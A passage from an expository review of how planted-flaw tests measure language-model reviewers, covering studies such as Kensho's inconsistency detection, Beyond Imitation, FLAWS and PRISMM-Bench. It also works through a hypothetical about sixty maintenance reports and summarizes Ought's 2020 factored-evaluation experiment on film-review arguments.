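The reviewers also reported problems in the unedited copies. Zubeldia and colleagues used language models and programs to classify each of these reports as real, false or ambiguous. With only a list of planted errors, they would have had to count them all as false alarms. Skepthical reported 106 problems in the 15 unedited astrophysics papers, and only three were clearly false, though some of the other 103 may be ambiguous rather than real. The researchers also used Skepthical's own mathematics module to check all the mathematical reports, which could have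 made its false-alarm rate look lower than it was.

Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) describes the same problem. Kensho, an AI company owned by S&P Global, had financial experts plant inconsistencies in 500 documents with a median length of about 60 pages. GPT-5 found 64% of them, and the newer GPT-5.5 found 76%. Financial experts then examined other inconsistencies that GPT-5 reported and judged more than half to be real flaws in the original documents. On average, GPT-5 found about one such flaw per financial document and three per research paper.

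*SYNTHWORLDS* contains a flaw of this kind. Its introduction gives 6,920 as the number of documents in each world, but its data description gives 6,290. A reviewer who reported this discrepancy would be right, but a list of planted errors would not include it.

Unexpected reports can also be almost entirely wrong. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), researchers searched a document that sets out how an AI model should behave, without planting anything in it. One method reported 221 possible inconsistencies, of which the researchers confirmed three. Two methods that read the whole document reported 25 between them, and none was real. They often flagged a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. Someone therefore has to check every unexpected report, which requires the judgment that planting was supposed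 to make unnecessary.

Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a language model insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 conference papers. Their review system found more than 70% of those that contradicted a paper's main claims. When they tested it on papers withdrawn because of real errors, its reviews matched the stated reason in only 16% of cases and raised a similar concern in 26%.

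The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, and some withdrawal notices were vague, so the type of flaw is not the only difference between them and the planted contradictions. But people who read 50 of the planted contradictions rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences, so awkward wording may have made some easier to find. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found nine of twelve absurd insertions but only six of twelve plausible reversals of meaning. This also suggests that flaws are easier to find when they stand out, though the difference is only three items.

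The choice of flaws can also make a test harder. *FLAWS* (2025) used a language model to discard planted errors that the model predicted reviewers would find more than about 20% of the time. Low scores on the remaining errors partly reflect this filter. Detection rates for planted flaws are therefore more useful for comparing reviewers on the same set than for estimating how many real flaws a reviewer would find.

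Instead of planting flaws, researchers can collect ones that people have already found. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) contains 384 inconsistencies taken from peer reviews of 353 machine learning papers. The two most common kinds were mismatches between a figure and the text, and inconsistencies within a figure. A program that edits only text could create the first kind but not the second.

Such a collection still omits whatever the human readers missed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models found only one of 13 contradictions a human reader had noted in cancer research papers, but they found some the reader had missed.

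### Sixty reports with one planted inconsistency

Suppose an experimenter takes 60 two-page maintenance reports from a factory. Reports 12 and 47 both record that a technician replaced valve 7 in March. The experimenter changes the statement in report 47 to "valve 7 still has its original parts," then randomly divides the reports among twelve workers, five each.

The chance that one worker receives both reports is 4/59, or 6.8%. Otherwise, two workers each have to pass on a routine detail about a valve before the aggregator can detect the conflict.

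The experimenter knows exactly which words changed, that the two reports agreed before the change, and whether the group names them. The experimenter is less sure that the reports now conflict, because report 30 might mention that the factory has two valves numbered 7, one in each building. Somebody has to read all 60 reports to rule this out, which is feasible with 120 pages but not with a million.

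The experimenter also doesn't know how many other conflicts the reports contain. Suppose the group flags six conflicts, including the planted one. If only the planted one counts, 17% of the flagged conflicts are correct. If an engineer from the factory checks the other five and confirms three, the figure is 67%. Neither number measures how many real conflicts the group missed.

A second group can help estimate the total number of real conflicts that nobody planted. Suppose the first group finds six, the second finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's six. If it also found half of all such conflicts, there are about ten in total. This assumes that the groups' findings are independent. Two groups of the same model will tend to notice the same conflicts, which makes the estimate too low.

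The experimenter should also give the group the unedited reports. If the group flags valve 7 in those too, it was not responding to the planted change. The experimenter also needs to limit the number of flags, because a group that flagged all 1,770 pairs of reports would always include the right pair.

One planted flaw gives only a single success or failure. If the experimenter makes 100 versions with the flaw in different places and the group finds 70, its detection rate is 70%, plus or minus nine percentage points. That figure is reliable for flaws like the one about the valve, but if the group found only 26% of natural flaws, it would miss about seven of the ten real conflicts.

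### Judging one step of an argument

Ought's 2020 experiment came closer to open questions, because people had to judge how to interpret a text. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then wrote a short argument for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against it.

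Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the step was to be valid. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain Evans, 2020) reports that judges who saw a claim without its argument could not tell true from false. With full arguments, Ought accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, while rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose the cut-offs for this result after seeing the data. With another setting, it accepted 12 true claims and nine false ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and arguments with subclaims did not clearly work better than quotes alone. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, commented that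 the results were not very conclusive.

The method could detect a false claim when one step was visibly implausible, but it had more trouble when the evidence against a claim was spread through the review. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", words Ebert used to comment on immature adults. Other remarks in the review made the characters' ages clear, including one that a character had graduated from college, but the second expert could not fit enough of them into a 200-character quote.

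Judges also overlooked missing evidence. They accepted an argument that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world, although its subclaims showed only that the reviewer was glad the film itself had spread. The second expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotes.

Some true claims failed because their evidence was indirect. For example, two paragraphs of description in a review may show that a film is good without saying so, and a few short quotes from them don't convey this. Ought expected larger arguments to help in such cases but had not tested this.

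The answers were less certain than in the other designs. In the setting where nine false claims were accepted and twelve true ones rejected, Ought later found that the truth of the claim was unclear in eight of these 21 cases. The claims and the arguments for them also came from Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited short arguments.

Ought did not have any judges read the whole review, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes came from splitting the argument. If people who had read everything also misjudged a third of the claims, splitting would have added few mistakes. The reviews were only about a page long, so this comparison would have taken little effort.
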